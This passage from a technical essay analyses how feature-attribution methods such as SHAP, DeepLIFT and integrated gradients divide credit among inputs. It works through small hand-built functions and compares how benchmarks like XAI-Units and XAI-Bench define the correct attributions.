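The closest thing to a defence of SHAP is that its critics are using it to answer the wrong question. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) describes attributions as statistics of a function, just as a mean is a statistic of a dataset. A statistic can be correct while people draw invalid conclusions from it. The paper compares attributions to the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. People often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Among the invalid readings of attributions, the paper lists "a score of zero means the feature is irrelevant".

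On this view, the scores (0, 1/4) in the two-input table are correct averages. They measure how much the expected output changes as we learn each feature, averaged over the two possible orders. A reader who understands this would not infer that $x_1$ has no effect. Likewise, a score of −0.25 for $ax^n - x$ correctly reflects that the output is lower at 1 than at 0.

This defends the mathematics better than it defends the usual practice. Bordt and colleagues also argue that feature attributions lack a clear interpretation. All of them are meant to identify the important features, but they give very different results, so they cannot all express the same idea of importance. The uniqueness theorem does not settle which idea is right, because it leaves open the choice of value function, which is what Marques-Silva and his coauthors criticize.

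Sarpong and Commey similarly treat a disagreement between methods as a choice between sets of axioms. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats logical relevance as the only possible standard, but it is less helpful to a user who has never chosen any axioms and takes a score of zero at face value.

Létoffé and colleagues also reject the defence that SHAP has proved itself through use. They quote a 2025 thesis that acknowledges criticisms of SHAP but points to its discoveries in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations. They answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Their counterexamples mean that a low SHAP score is not enough to conclude that a feature did not matter for a prediction, though they do not show that any particular published conclusion is wrong.

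A natural objection to Bilodeau's theorem is that it describes a worst case. It guarantees that any rule for reading the scores fails on some models, not that it fails on a typical trained network. The functions $ax^n - x$ weaken this objection because they are smooth and have no hidden bump, but the figure of a quarter still depends on how we choose $a$ and $x$. Günther and colleagues say that their results do not make explanations wrong or useless, and that explanations can still serve as a heuristic for exploring data or debugging code. Their concern is with high-stakes uses, where people expect to draw reliable conclusions about other inputs.

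Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether the output rises when the input goes from 2 to 2.5, we can run the model at 2.5, and that one run distinguishes $f$ from $g$. We can estimate how often small random changes to an example raise the output from 100 random trials, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, however many features there are. But people often turn to SHAP or DeepLIFT because they don't yet have such a specific question, and "Why did the model give this output?" doesn't specify which inputs to try.

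A direct query also answers a specific question about the two-input table. Starting from (1, 1), changing $x_2$ to 0 leaves the output at 1, and changing $x_1$ to 0 raises it to 3/2. These two extra runs show that, from this point, changing $x_1$ alone affects the output and changing $x_2$ alone does not. That can't be read from the exact scores of (0, 1/4), even though computing them took all four entries of the table.

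## What a test counts as the correct attribution

We can test a model's predictions by comparing them with what happened, such as whether a patient had the disease. Explanations have no such given answer, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out, so whoever designs a test of SHAP or DeepLIFT has to define the correct scores. A small function makes those scores easy to calculate once they are defined, but it doesn't determine which definition to use.

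Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the truth about the process that generated the data from the truth about the model. Suppose a gene causes a disease, but a network trained to predict the disease ignores that gene. A score of zero for the gene is then faithful, because faithfulness concerns the network, even though the score is wrong about the disease. With a hand-built network the two truths coincide, but several different lists of scores can still count as correct.

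### One switch, five ground truths

Let $x$ be a number and $c$ a switch, either 0 or 1, that sets the weight on $x$ to 1 or 3:

$$f(x, c) = (1 + 2c)\,x$$

At $x = 2$, $c = 1$ the output is 6, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 0. With only $x$ on, the output is $f(2,0) = 2$, and with only $c$ on, it is $f(0,1) = 0$. So $x$ adds 2 if we switch it on before $c$ and 6 if we switch it on after, while $c$ adds 0 or 4. Averaging over the two orders gives exact SHAP scores of 4 for $x$ and 2 for $c$. Benchmarks use at least four other kinds of ground truth:

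| Ground truth | $x$ | $c$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term of the formula (weight times value) | 6 | 0 | What does $x$ contribute at its current weight? |
| Exact Shapley values | 4 | 2 | How do we divide the change of 6, averaging over both orders? |
| Change when the input is set to its baseline | 6 | 4 | How far does the output fall if only this input returns to 0? |
| Gradient | 3 | 4 | How fast does the output change with this input? |
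| Mask of relevant inputs | relevant | relevant | Does the output depend on this input at all? |

If a test treats weight times value as the correct attribution, exact SHAP has a mean squared error of 4, even though its scores are computed correctly. If the test uses exact Shapley values instead, a method that returns (6, 0) has the same error.

Koenen and Wright's simulation and the climate benchmark used the terms of the formula as the ground truth. This choice is harmless for the additive functions they tested, because an input's term (measured from the baseline), its exact single-baseline Shapley value and the change from resetting that input to its baseline all equal $g_i(x_i) - g_i(b_i)$. When inputs interact, the formula no longer determines how to split the credit between them. We can also write the switch function as $x + 2cx$, where the first term is 2 and depends on $x$ alone,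 while the second is 4 and depends on both inputs.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a component's correct attribution as the change in output when they remove it. They take the idea from an image benchmark of synthetic birds, in which the designers can remove a wing or a beak without leaving an artefact, and extend it to black-and-white images, tables and time series. This measures the model directly, but in the switch example the two changes sum to 10 instead of 6, so no complete method can match them. In the saturated network, either input alone keeps the output at 1, so the changes are (0, 0) and the test would count the (1/2, 1/2) from DeepLIFT and SHAP as wrong. Sarpong and Commey likewise distinguish splitting a prediction into contributions from asking how it would change under an intervention.

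The gradient enters many tests through a measure called infidelity. It changes the input by a random amount $I$ and compares the actual change in the output with the change that the scores predict:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

For $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, only the slopes (2, −3) give zero infidelity for all input changes. With the baseline (1, 0), DeepLIFT and exact SHAP both give the input (3, 1) scores of (4, −3), so a tester has to divide each score by that feature's difference from the baseline before measuring infidelity. For small input changes to a smooth function, infidelity is lowest when the attributions match the local slope, which DeepLIFT was designed to avoid using.

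A mask marks which inputs matter, but not how much each one matters. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded picture-book backgrounds and counts the pixels of the shape as correct. The backgrounds have the same distribution for all six classes, so the network can't use them to identify the class. On photographs, a mask around a bird would be less reliable, because the network might also use the background. Very different attributions can satisfy the same mask. In the switch example, (6, 0), (4, 2) and (1, 5) would all pass, because each gives the whole score to relevant inputs.

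### The XAI-Units results

Lee and colleagues compare attribution methods on hand-built networks with ten inputs, plus ten cancelling switches in the test of conflicting inputs. Each dataset has 4,000 examples, of which they use 1,000 to evaluate the attributions, and they repeat the experiment in five trials with different random weights. The mean squared errors against the benchmark's ground truth were:

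| Test | DeepLIFT | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Conflicting inputs | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| Interacting inputs | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| Boolean AND | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| Boolean OR | 0.000 | 0.352 | 0.010 |

On the interacting test, the errors varied a lot between trials, with standard deviations of 0.108 for KernelSHAP and 0.067 for Shapley sampling. In the table, DeepLIFT is the most accurate method on every test except the one with conflicting inputs, where Shapley sampling is about three times as accurate. These results may be misleading at face value because the benchmark's appendix defines the correct scores differently from test to test.

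The interacting test uses functions like the switch example, with random weights. To compute the ground truth, the test first sets $x$ to zero and credits $x$ with the change, then sets $c$ to zero and credits $c$ with any remaining change. In the example, $x$ gets $6 - 0 = 6$, which is its weight times its value. With $x$ already at zero, changing $c$ does nothing, so $c$ gets 0.

In the conflicting test, a switch cancels an input entirely. The function is $(1 - c)\,x$, which is the same kind of function with weights of 1 and 0. Here, however, the ground truth comes from setting the switch to zero first. At $x = 2$, $c = 1$, the output is 0. Setting $c$ to zero raises the output to 2, so $c$ gets −2. Setting $x$ to zero then lowers it to 0, so $x$ gets 2.

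| Scores of $(x, c)$ at (2, 1) | Interacting: $(1 + 2c)\,x$ | Conflicting: $(1 - c)\,x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set $x$ to zero first | (6, 0), the benchmark's truth | (0, 0) |
| Set $c$ to zero first | (2, 4) | (2, −2), the benchmark's truth |
| Exact SHAP | (4, 2) | (1, −1) |
| DeepLIFT on the hand-built networks | (6, 0) | (0, 0) |

DeepLIFT gives the scores for setting $x$ to zero first in both cases. The benchmark uses that order in the test where DeepLIFT is perfect and the opposite order in the test where it fails. If Lee and colleagues had swapped the two orders, DeepLIFT would have had no error on conflicting inputs. On interacting inputs, its error would have been four times that of exact SHAP (16 against 4 in the example). Exact SHAP is the average of the two orders, so it has the same error whichever one the benchmark chooses. (Another network that computes the same function could get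 different DeepLIFT scores.)

We can estimate how much of each method's error comes from the test's definition of the correct attribution. The XAI-Units documentation page *datagenerator.conflicting* lists the default settings as weights between −1 and 1, normally distributed inputs, and a 50% chance that a switch cancels its input. If the weights are uniform and the inputs have variance 1, a method that returns (0, 0) for every cancelled pair has an expected error of 1/6, or about 0.167, close to DeepLIFT's 0.175. Exact SHAP is off by half as much on each score, so its error would be a quarter of DeepLIFT's, or about 0.044. Most of Shapley sampling's error of 0.055 therefore comes from defining the correct answer differently, and more sampling would not remove that part.

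Even exact SHAP is also expected to show some error on the interacting test. By default, XAI-Units' *datagenerator.interacting_features* uses four inputs in two pairs, with half the switches off. If the weights are again uniform, the expected error of exact SHAP is 1/12, or about 0.083. In the XAI-Units *Quickstart*, a demonstration with these defaults gave Shapley sampling an error of 0.069.

KernelSHAP's error of 0.470 on conflicting inputs is more than ten times the error exact SHAP would have, so nearly all of it comes from estimation. In the demonstration, which has only three inputs and their three switches, KernelSHAP had a lower error (0.045) than DeepLIFT (0.142). DeepLIFT had the lower error in the full benchmark.

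The Boolean tests don't favour either method's definition. They code true as 1 and false as −1, and their ground truth divides the change in output equally among the inputs that differ from a reference. Suppose three of the ten inputs to an AND are false. The output is −1, compared with 1 for the all-true reference, so each false input gets −2/3. (The printed formula gives these scores the opposite sign, but DeepLIFT's zero error suggests that the software uses the correct one.) The false inputs are interchangeable, so their exact Shapley values with the same reference are also −2/3 each.

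Exact SHAP would therefore have no error on AND or OR. Computing it would require only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sets of inputs per example, but Lee and colleagues tested only the two estimators. If true and false are equally common, giving every input a score of zero would produce an error of about 0.09 on AND, much lower than KernelSHAP's 0.355. These rows are evidence about the estimators and their settings, and do not count against Shapley values.

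The benchmark has three other tabular tests. One covers "pertinent negatives", inputs for which zero is informative, such as a heart rate of 0. All three methods had zero error on it, but the printed definition makes this easy. It defines the correct score as the change in output when an input is set to zero, so an input that is already zero gets a correct score of 0, even though Lee and colleagues say a good method should give it a nonzero score. The test on threshold functions has no ground truth and measures only how much the scores change. Shapley sampling was the most stable at 0.825, compared with 1.896 for DeepLIFT and 2.089 for KernelSHAP. On a classifier with some irrelevant inputs, only DeepLIFT gave those inputs any credit, because of how the Captum software library handles the softmax.

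### Why DeepLIFT gives conflicting inputs a score of zero

A hand-built network can cancel an input $x$ by giving its switch $c$ a large negative weight, as in the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10c)$. At $x = 2$, $c = 1$, the sum inside the ReLU is −8, compared with 0 at the baseline, but the unit's output is 0 in both cases. The Rescale multiplier is therefore $0/(-8) = 0$, and neither input gets any credit. Integrated gradients has the same problem because the unit stays off along the straight path from the baseline to the example. Both methods had errors of 0.175.

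The RevealCancel rule does better and gives the exact SHAP scores. The positive part, +2, has an effect of 2 on its own and 0 once the negative part is present, so it gets the average, 1. The negative part gets −1. Lee and colleagues used Captum's version of DeepLIFT, which applies Rescale, so their benchmark does not test RevealCancel.

DeepLIFT's attribution of (0, 0) is hard to defend for this example, whether or not we accept the benchmark's ground truth. Turning off the switch alone would raise the output to 2, yet the switch gets a score of zero. The attribution is wrong under exact Shapley values, under the benchmark's own definition, and under the change in output when each input is reset alone, which gives (0, −2). It is right only if we set $x$ to zero first.

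*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied this failure in trained networks. Three of its five authors also worked on XAI-Units. The paper found that, on average, 49% of the units in these networks had conflicts that gradient-based methods miss, and it counts DeepLIFT with Rescale among those methods. In its example, such methods return (0, 0) for $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0).

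The paper that introduces CAFE measures a conflict by the full effect that one input cancels, here 0.9, and treats any score of smaller magnitude as underreporting it. By this standard, RevealCancel's scores of (0.45, −0.45) are too small, and so are the exact Shapley values, which are identical. CAFE tracks positive and negative effects separately and returns (0.9, −0.9) at its most sensitive setting. At that setting, it also did best in all the paper's synthetic tests of conflicting features. A ground truth that counts the full cancelled effect will favour a method designed to report it, just as a ground truth of exact Shapley values favours SHAP.

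Dejl and colleagues had no correct scores for trained networks, so they used infidelity instead, for which lower is better. With small changes to the input, DeepLIFT and Shapley sampling were nearly level on COMPAS, at 12.01 and 11.92. DeepLIFT was clearly better on German credit data (0.024 against 0.048), and Shapley sampling was better on a dataset of forest cover types (578 against 616). Shapley sampling's clear advantage on conflicting inputs in XAI-Units does not carry over to this measure.

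### Two benchmarks that rank SHAP methods in opposite orders

Using exact Shapley values as the ground truth still requires choosing a value function. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, chose the conditional version for their benchmark, XAI-Bench. They generate data from known distributions, so they can calculate the conditional averages exactly. For example, if two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.5 and one of them is 2, the other averages 1.

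One test used a network trained on a nonlinear additive function of correlated features and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the exact conditional Shapley values. The correlation was 0.930 for SHAPR, a version of KernelSHAP that estimates conditional SHAP, and 0.810 for ordinary SHAP, which treats the features as independent. Because SHAPR estimates the same values that the test counts as correct, its higher correlation is evidence that it estimates them well, not that conditional scores are more faithful.

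On the same network, the methods ranked differently under other measures. breakDown, which adds features greedily, had the lowest correlation with the Shapley values (−0.127) but the highest monotonicity (0.562). Monotonicity measures whether the effects of features follow their ranking when we add them one at a time. Random scores got 0.525, so breakDown's first place is little evidence that its attributions are better.

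The reversal was larger on a simulated dataset of wine ratings. For a decision tree, SHAPR's attributions had the highest correlation with the Shapley values (0.945) but the lowest score of all seven methods on remove-and-retrain, which removes the top-ranked features and trains a new model without them. SHAPR scored 0.549, lower than the 0.698 for random attributions. However, remove-and-retrain is a poor test of attributions for one fixed model, because the new model can use correlated features in place of those removed.

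Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, use the terms of the model's formula as the correct attributions. They criticize earlier tests for using regression coefficients. For $2x$ at $x = 3$ with a baseline of zero, the coefficient is 2, but the contribution is 6.

When a term involves several inputs, the test compares the term's value with the sum of those inputs' scores. If terms share an input, all their inputs go into one group. For the switch example, the test would check only that the scores of $x$ and $c$ add up to 6. Exact SHAP's (4, 2) passes, and so do (6, 0) and (40, −34). The test therefore doesn't assume a particular way of dividing an interaction between inputs, but it also cannot detect a bad division.

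Carmichael and Scheirer tested five methods, not including DeepLIFT, on 2,000 synthetic formulas and on models of real data. SHAP came closest to the ground truth throughout. On the Boston housing data, its average cosine distance from the truth (0 when two lists of scores are proportional) was 0.001 for both an additive model built from smooth curves and an additive neural network, while SHAPR's was 0.111 and 0.209. XAI-Bench had ranked SHAPR ahead of SHAP, and Carmichael and Scheirer found SHAPR's result surprising. The two methods' different value functions probably explain much of it. In an additive model, marginal SHAP gives each feature exactly its own term minus the term's average, whereas conditional SHAP, which SHAPR estimates, moves some of the credit to correlated features.

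Carmichael and Scheirer report that all five methods, including SHAP, get worse as formulas have more features and more interactions. For SHAP, the growing error must come from estimating the scores, because exact marginal SHAP would match their ground truth for every formula, however many interactions it contained. Shapley values are linear and complete, so the scores that come from each term add up to that term's value minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing.

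### Stating the question first

Either of Lee and colleagues' two orders can be reasonable, depending on the question. Their example of an interaction is a credit model in which the importance of a salary depends on whether the client is old or young. For a lender who wants to know what the salary contributes for this client, it makes sense to keep the age fixed and remove the salary first. Their example of a conflict is a hospital model in which a normal temperature lowers the estimated risk of death unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. A doctor who wants to know what the temperature would have contributed without the drug would remove the drug first. Someone with no reason to prefer either order could ask for the average, and exact SHAP would then be correct by definition. It is misleading to add up a method's results across tests based on different questions and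 call the total its accuracy.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that a tester should state the claim an explanation makes, choose comparisons that can test it, and say how to combine the results. They prove that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how much of the output the chosen inputs preserve on their own, and comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls without them.

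Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two features in opposite orders, even in a loan model with only three inputs. Suppose missed payments on card A, card B or both add 0.6 to the probability of refusal, and a short credit history adds 0.4. An applicant with all three problems has a refusal probability of 1. If we name only one reason, sufficiency favours card A over the short history, because card A alone gives a probability of 0.6 and the history alone gives 0.4. Comprehensiveness favours the short history, because removing it lowers the probability by 0.4, while clearing card A alone changes nothing, since card B still adds the 0.6. The exact Shapley values, from a baseline with none of the problems, are 0.3 for each card and 0.4 for the history.

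An applicant who wants to know which single problem to fix needs comprehensiveness, while an auditor checking whether the stated reason alone could have made refusal likely needs sufficiency. The choice has legal consequences in the United States, where lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Shanklin and colleagues examine one bank's proposed procedure for selecting these reasons, which uses average single-baseline Shapley values, and conclude that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open.

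## How each method divides credit when inputs interact

When inputs interact, part of the output depends on them jointly, and an attribution method has to divide that part among them. We compare how exact SHAP and DeepLIFT do this on three small functions that, for inputs of 0 or 1, match the logical operations AND (both inputs are 1), OR (at least one is 1) and XOR (exactly one is 1). The baseline is (0, 0) unless stated otherwise.

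### The minimum of two inputs

Suppose a bakery has enough flour for 5 loaves and enough yeast for 3, so it can bake 3. The number of loaves is the minimum of the two inputs, which a network can compute with one ReLU:

$$\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

At (5, 3) the sum inside the ReLU rises from 0 to 2, and so does the unit's output, so the Rescale multiplier is 2/2 = 1. The unit's change of 2 therefore consists of +5 from $x_1$ and −3 from $x_2$. The network subtracts this unit from $x_1$, which also reaches the output directly and contributes 5 that way:

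$$\phi_1 = 5 - 5 = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = 0 - (-3) = 3$$

Rescale gives the yeast credit for all three loaves. RevealCancel looks at the +5 and the −3 separately:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12(5 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 0) = 3.5, \qquad \Delta y^- = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 5) = -1.5$$

The scores are then $5 - 3.5 = 1.5$ for the flour and $0 - (-1.5) = 1.5$ for the yeast. Exact SHAP gives the same scores. Neither ingredient makes any bread without the other, so whichever is added second contributes all 3 loaves, and each averages 1.5 over the two orders.

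Shrikumar and colleagues consider the Rescale scores misleading because both inputs are relevant to a minimum. Integrated gradients also returns (0, 3), since $x_2$ is the smaller input along the whole straight path from the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi are more sympathetic to this answer, which makes sense if we think of the smaller input as the critical one, as a baker deciding what to buy next would if yeast were the bottleneck. They contrast it with single-baseline SHAP scores of 2.5 and −1.5 at (5, 1), but their own definition gives 0.5 each.

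As a division of credit, though, (0, 3) is awkward because the flour scores zero even though the bakery would lose all three loaves without it. The Rescale scores can also jump. With flour for 5 loaves, increasing the yeast from enough for 4.99 loaves to enough for 5.01 changes the scores from (0, 4.99) to (5, 0), while the output rises by only 0.01. The DeepLIFT paper criticized gradient times input for jumps like this, which DeepLIFT was meant to prevent.

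Under Rescale, adding more of an ingredient can lower its score. With yeast for 3 loaves, raising the flour from 2 to 5 increases the output from 2 to 3, but the flour's Rescale score falls from 2 to 0. Its exact SHAP score rises from 1 to 1.5. Rescale therefore violates demand monotonicity, the requirement that singles out single-baseline SHAP in Sundararajan and Najmi's theorem.

Exact SHAP splits the credit equally, giving (1.5, 1.5) whether the bakery has flour for 5 loaves or for 500, so the scores do not show which ingredient is scarce.

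### Two motifs that must occur together

Shrikumar and colleagues used simulated DNA to test whether a trained network can show the same problem. Proteins that regulate genes bind to short DNA patterns called motifs, and some biological signals depend on a combination of motifs. The researchers generated 200-letter sequences and inserted up to three copies of the motif for each of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only the GATA1 motif, a quarter only the TAL1 motif, and a quarter neither.

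They trained one network to predict three labels: whether GATA1 was present, whether TAL1 was present, and whether both were. The network had two convolutional layers, an averaging layer and a fully connected layer. For the baseline, they set every position to the average frequencies of the four letters. They then found the five best matches to each motif in each test sequence and added up the scores of the letters in each match.

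For the "both" label, each motif should score highly, and more highly when the other is also present. For the GATA1 label, TAL1 should score low. A method missed TAL1 if, in a sequence with both motifs, it gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less for the "both" label. Rescale, integrated gradients and gradient times input occasionally missed TAL1. RevealCancel had no misses, even when applied only to the fully connected layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, also had no misses, but it wrongly gave TAL1 credit for the GATA1 label.

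The calculation for the minimum suggests how Rescale can miss a motif. If a unit in the network compares the two motif signals by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, Rescale can give the stronger signal no credit. But a network can also represent AND as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and Rescale then gives each input 1/2 at (1, 1). A trained network may use either form or a mixture, which would be consistent with Rescale missing motifs only some of the time.

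This is better evidence against Rescale than for an equal split. A method only has to give a necessary motif a positive score to pass the test, so (0.1, 0.9) would pass as well as (0.5, 0.5). The test also did not include exact SHAP.

The RevealCancel scores fell into tiers according to how many copies of a motif a sequence contained. One copy of TAL1 is enough for the label, so when there were several, RevealCancel spread the credit for TAL1's presence across them. A copy that matches the motif perfectly can therefore score low because the other copies make it redundant.

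### A sum with a ceiling

A capped sum is a simple case of redundancy. Suppose a project needs \$1,000, and two donors pledge \$2,000 and \$1,000. In thousands of dollars, the amount raised towards the goal is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

This is the same saturated network that Shrikumar and colleagues used to criticize gradients, but now with unequal inputs. At (2, 1) the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −2, and the unit's output falls from 1 to 0. The Rescale multiplier is $(-1)/(-3) = \tfrac13$. Each input enters the ReLU with a weight of −1, and the ReLU enters the output with a weight of −1, so

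$$\phi_1 = 2 \times (-1) \times \tfrac13 \times (-1) = \tfrac23, \qquad \phi_2 = 1 \times (-1) \times \tfrac13 \times (-1) = \tfrac13$$

RevealCancel gives the same scores, because both inputs fall into its negative part and share it in proportion to their changes. Integrated gradients also gives these scores. Along the path $(2t, t)$, the output rises until $3t = 1$ and then stays flat, so both slopes are 1 for a third of the path, and the scores are $2 \times \tfrac13$ and $1 \times \tfrac13$.

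Exact SHAP gives (1/2, 1/2) instead. Either pledge covers the goal on its own, so the first donor to arrive adds 1 and the second adds 0. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each donor 1/2.

The difference between the methods varies as the pledges grow, even if we keep the first donor's pledge at twice the second's:

| Pledges | Output | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | Exact SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
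| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.9 | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.3) |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| (2, 1) | 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Below the ceiling, the function is linear and the methods agree. Above it, DeepLIFT always gives the larger donor two thirds of the credit. Exact SHAP gives that donor more than two thirds at first, because the smaller pledge cannot reach the goal alone, and less once it can.

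Whether credit should follow the size of the input or be shared equally seems to depend on what the inputs represent. If they are amounts of the same thing, as here, it seems natural for a donor who pledges twice as much to get twice the credit. If they are two fire alarms, each loud enough to wake the household, an equal split seems more sensible, even if one is twice as loud. For a trained network, "size" means the weighted change $w_i \Delta x_i$ that reaches the unit, so it depends on what the network has learned as well as on the raw input.

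One argument for proportional credit is that it does not depend on how we count the features. If the donor of \$2,000 pledges through two accounts of \$1,000 each, there are three interchangeable pledges, and exact SHAP gives 1/3 to each. The donor's total credit rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the amount pledged is the same. DeepLIFT gives the donor 2/3 either way.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe cutting every input into $m$ equal pieces, treating each piece as a feature and adding up the Shapley values of each input's pieces. As $m$ grows, adding the pieces in a random order traces a path that stays closer to the straight line from the baseline to the example. For a smooth function, the totals approach integrated gradients. In the capped sum at (2, 1), the first input's total is 0.5 with no cuts, 0.667 with two pieces per input and 0.65 with three, and the limit is 2/3. Exact SHAP and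 integrated gradients therefore apply the same averaging to pieces of different sizes.

The counterargument is that a whole feature is often the natural unit. A patient either has a blood test result or doesn't, and a doctor will rarely want to know the effect of learning a third of it.

Exact SHAP violates proportionality in the capped sum, while integrated gradients and Rescale violate demand monotonicity in the minimum. No method can meet both requirements along with Sundararajan and Najmi's other axioms, because under those axioms only integrated gradients satisfies proportionality and only a different method satisfies demand monotonicity.

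### When exact SHAP and integrated gradients coincide

Rescale agreed with integrated gradients on both functions, and this was not a coincidence. Consider any unit $g$ whose weighted sum $z$ comes directly from the inputs. Along the straight path, $z$ moves at a constant rate from $z^0$ to $z^0 + \Delta z$, so integrated gradients gives input $i$ the contribution

$$w_i \Delta x_i \int_0^1 g'(z^0 + t\,\Delta z)\,dt = w_i \Delta x_i\,\frac{g(z^0 + \Delta z) - g(z^0)}{\Delta z}$$

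The fraction on the right is the Rescale multiplier, so the two methods are identical for any network with one hidden layer and a linear output. In deeper networks, the sums inside later units may not change at a constant rate, so the methods can differ. The documentation in the developers' code repository, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, quotes independent researchers who found a very high correlation between the two methods in practice.

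We can therefore also learn about DeepLIFT with Rescale by comparing exact SHAP with integrated gradients. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) compare the two methods on functions that are common in statistical models. They first show that single-baseline SHAP and integrated gradients agree on additive functions, which have no interactions between inputs.

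They also agree on a plain product of inputs, $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$, even though its inputs interact strongly. For feature $j$, integrated gradients multiplies $x_j - b_j$ by the average value of the other factors' product along the path. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, each of those factors equals $(1-\alpha)b_i + \alpha x_i$. If we multiply them out, we get one term for every set $S$ of features at their actual values with the rest at the baseline, and its weight is $\alpha^{|S|}(1-\alpha)^{d-1-|S|}$. The average of that weight along the path is

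$$\int_0^1 \alpha^{|S|}(1-\alpha)^{d-1-|S|}\,d\alpha = \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}$$

which is exactly the weight in the Shapley formula. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey accordingly get (1/2, 1/2) from both methods. The agreement extends to any sum of one-feature curves and products of distinct features, which covers many of the interaction models that statisticians fit by hand.

It ends as soon as one factor is curved. For $x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1), exact SHAP gives (1/2, 1/2) because neither input has any effect without the other. Integrated gradients gives (1/3, 2/3), as if the function were a product of three factors, $x_1 \cdot x_2 \cdot x_2$, with a third of the credit for each. The methods also differ on the maximum, where integrated gradients gives everything to the larger input. (The condition that Feng and colleagues print for this is $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, but it should be $x_1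 > x_2$.)

Fitted networks only approximate these formulas, so Feng and colleagues also checked how much the approximation matters. They drew 10,000 examples with inputs uniform between −1 and 2, added noise to the output, and trained ReLU networks. They then compared the two methods at 100 random points, with every baseline value at 0.5. One function was additive, with five different curves. The other was

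$$x_1 + \dots + x_8 + x_1x_2 + 0.5\,x_3x_4^2 + 2\max(x_5, x_6) + 1.5\,|x_7 + x_8|$$

On the additive function the methods should agree, and on the fitted networks they differed only slightly. On the other function, the networks introduced small differences for $x_1$, where the methods agree on the true formula. For the inputs with more complicated interactions, the methods differed more, but not much more than they do on the true formula. Feng and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is not excessive and that users can choose by convenience. They prefer single-baseline SHAP because integrated gradients needs slopes, which decision trees do not have.

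Whether exact SHAP and integrated gradients disagree too much depends on the term and the point. For $0.5\,x_3x_4^2$ at (2, 2), their formulas give scores of (1.59, 2.34) for exact SHAP and (1.31, 2.63) for integrated gradients, a difference few users would mind. For $2\max(x_5, x_6)$ at (2, 1.9), exact SHAP gives (1.6, 1.4) and integrated gradients gives (3, 0). The distribution of differences over random points can look harmless even if the methods conflict completely about one input at some of those points.

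### Exclusive or

A network can compute XOR as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

At (1, 1) the output is $2 - 2 = 0$, the same as at the baseline. In DeepLIFT, the sum inside the first ReLU and its output both go from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 1 and each input gets +1. The sum inside the second ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. With the weight of −2, each input gets $-2 \times \tfrac12 = -1$ from this ReLU, so each input's total is 0. RevealCancel gives the same result because both inputs increase the sums. In exact SHAP, whichever input is switched on first adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, so each averages 0 over the two orders.

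The methods also agree at (1, 1) if we average over all four possible inputs as baselines:

| Baseline | Change in output | Scores of $(x_1, x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (0, −1) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Average | −1/2 | (−1/4, −1/4) |

We can learn little from this agreement about how the methods handle interactions, because they could not have differed on these cases. With the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1), only one input changes, so it must get all the credit for the change in output. With (0, 0), the two inputs change by the same amount and have the same weights throughout the network. The output doesn't change, so any method that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable inputs alike must give each input an attribution of 0.

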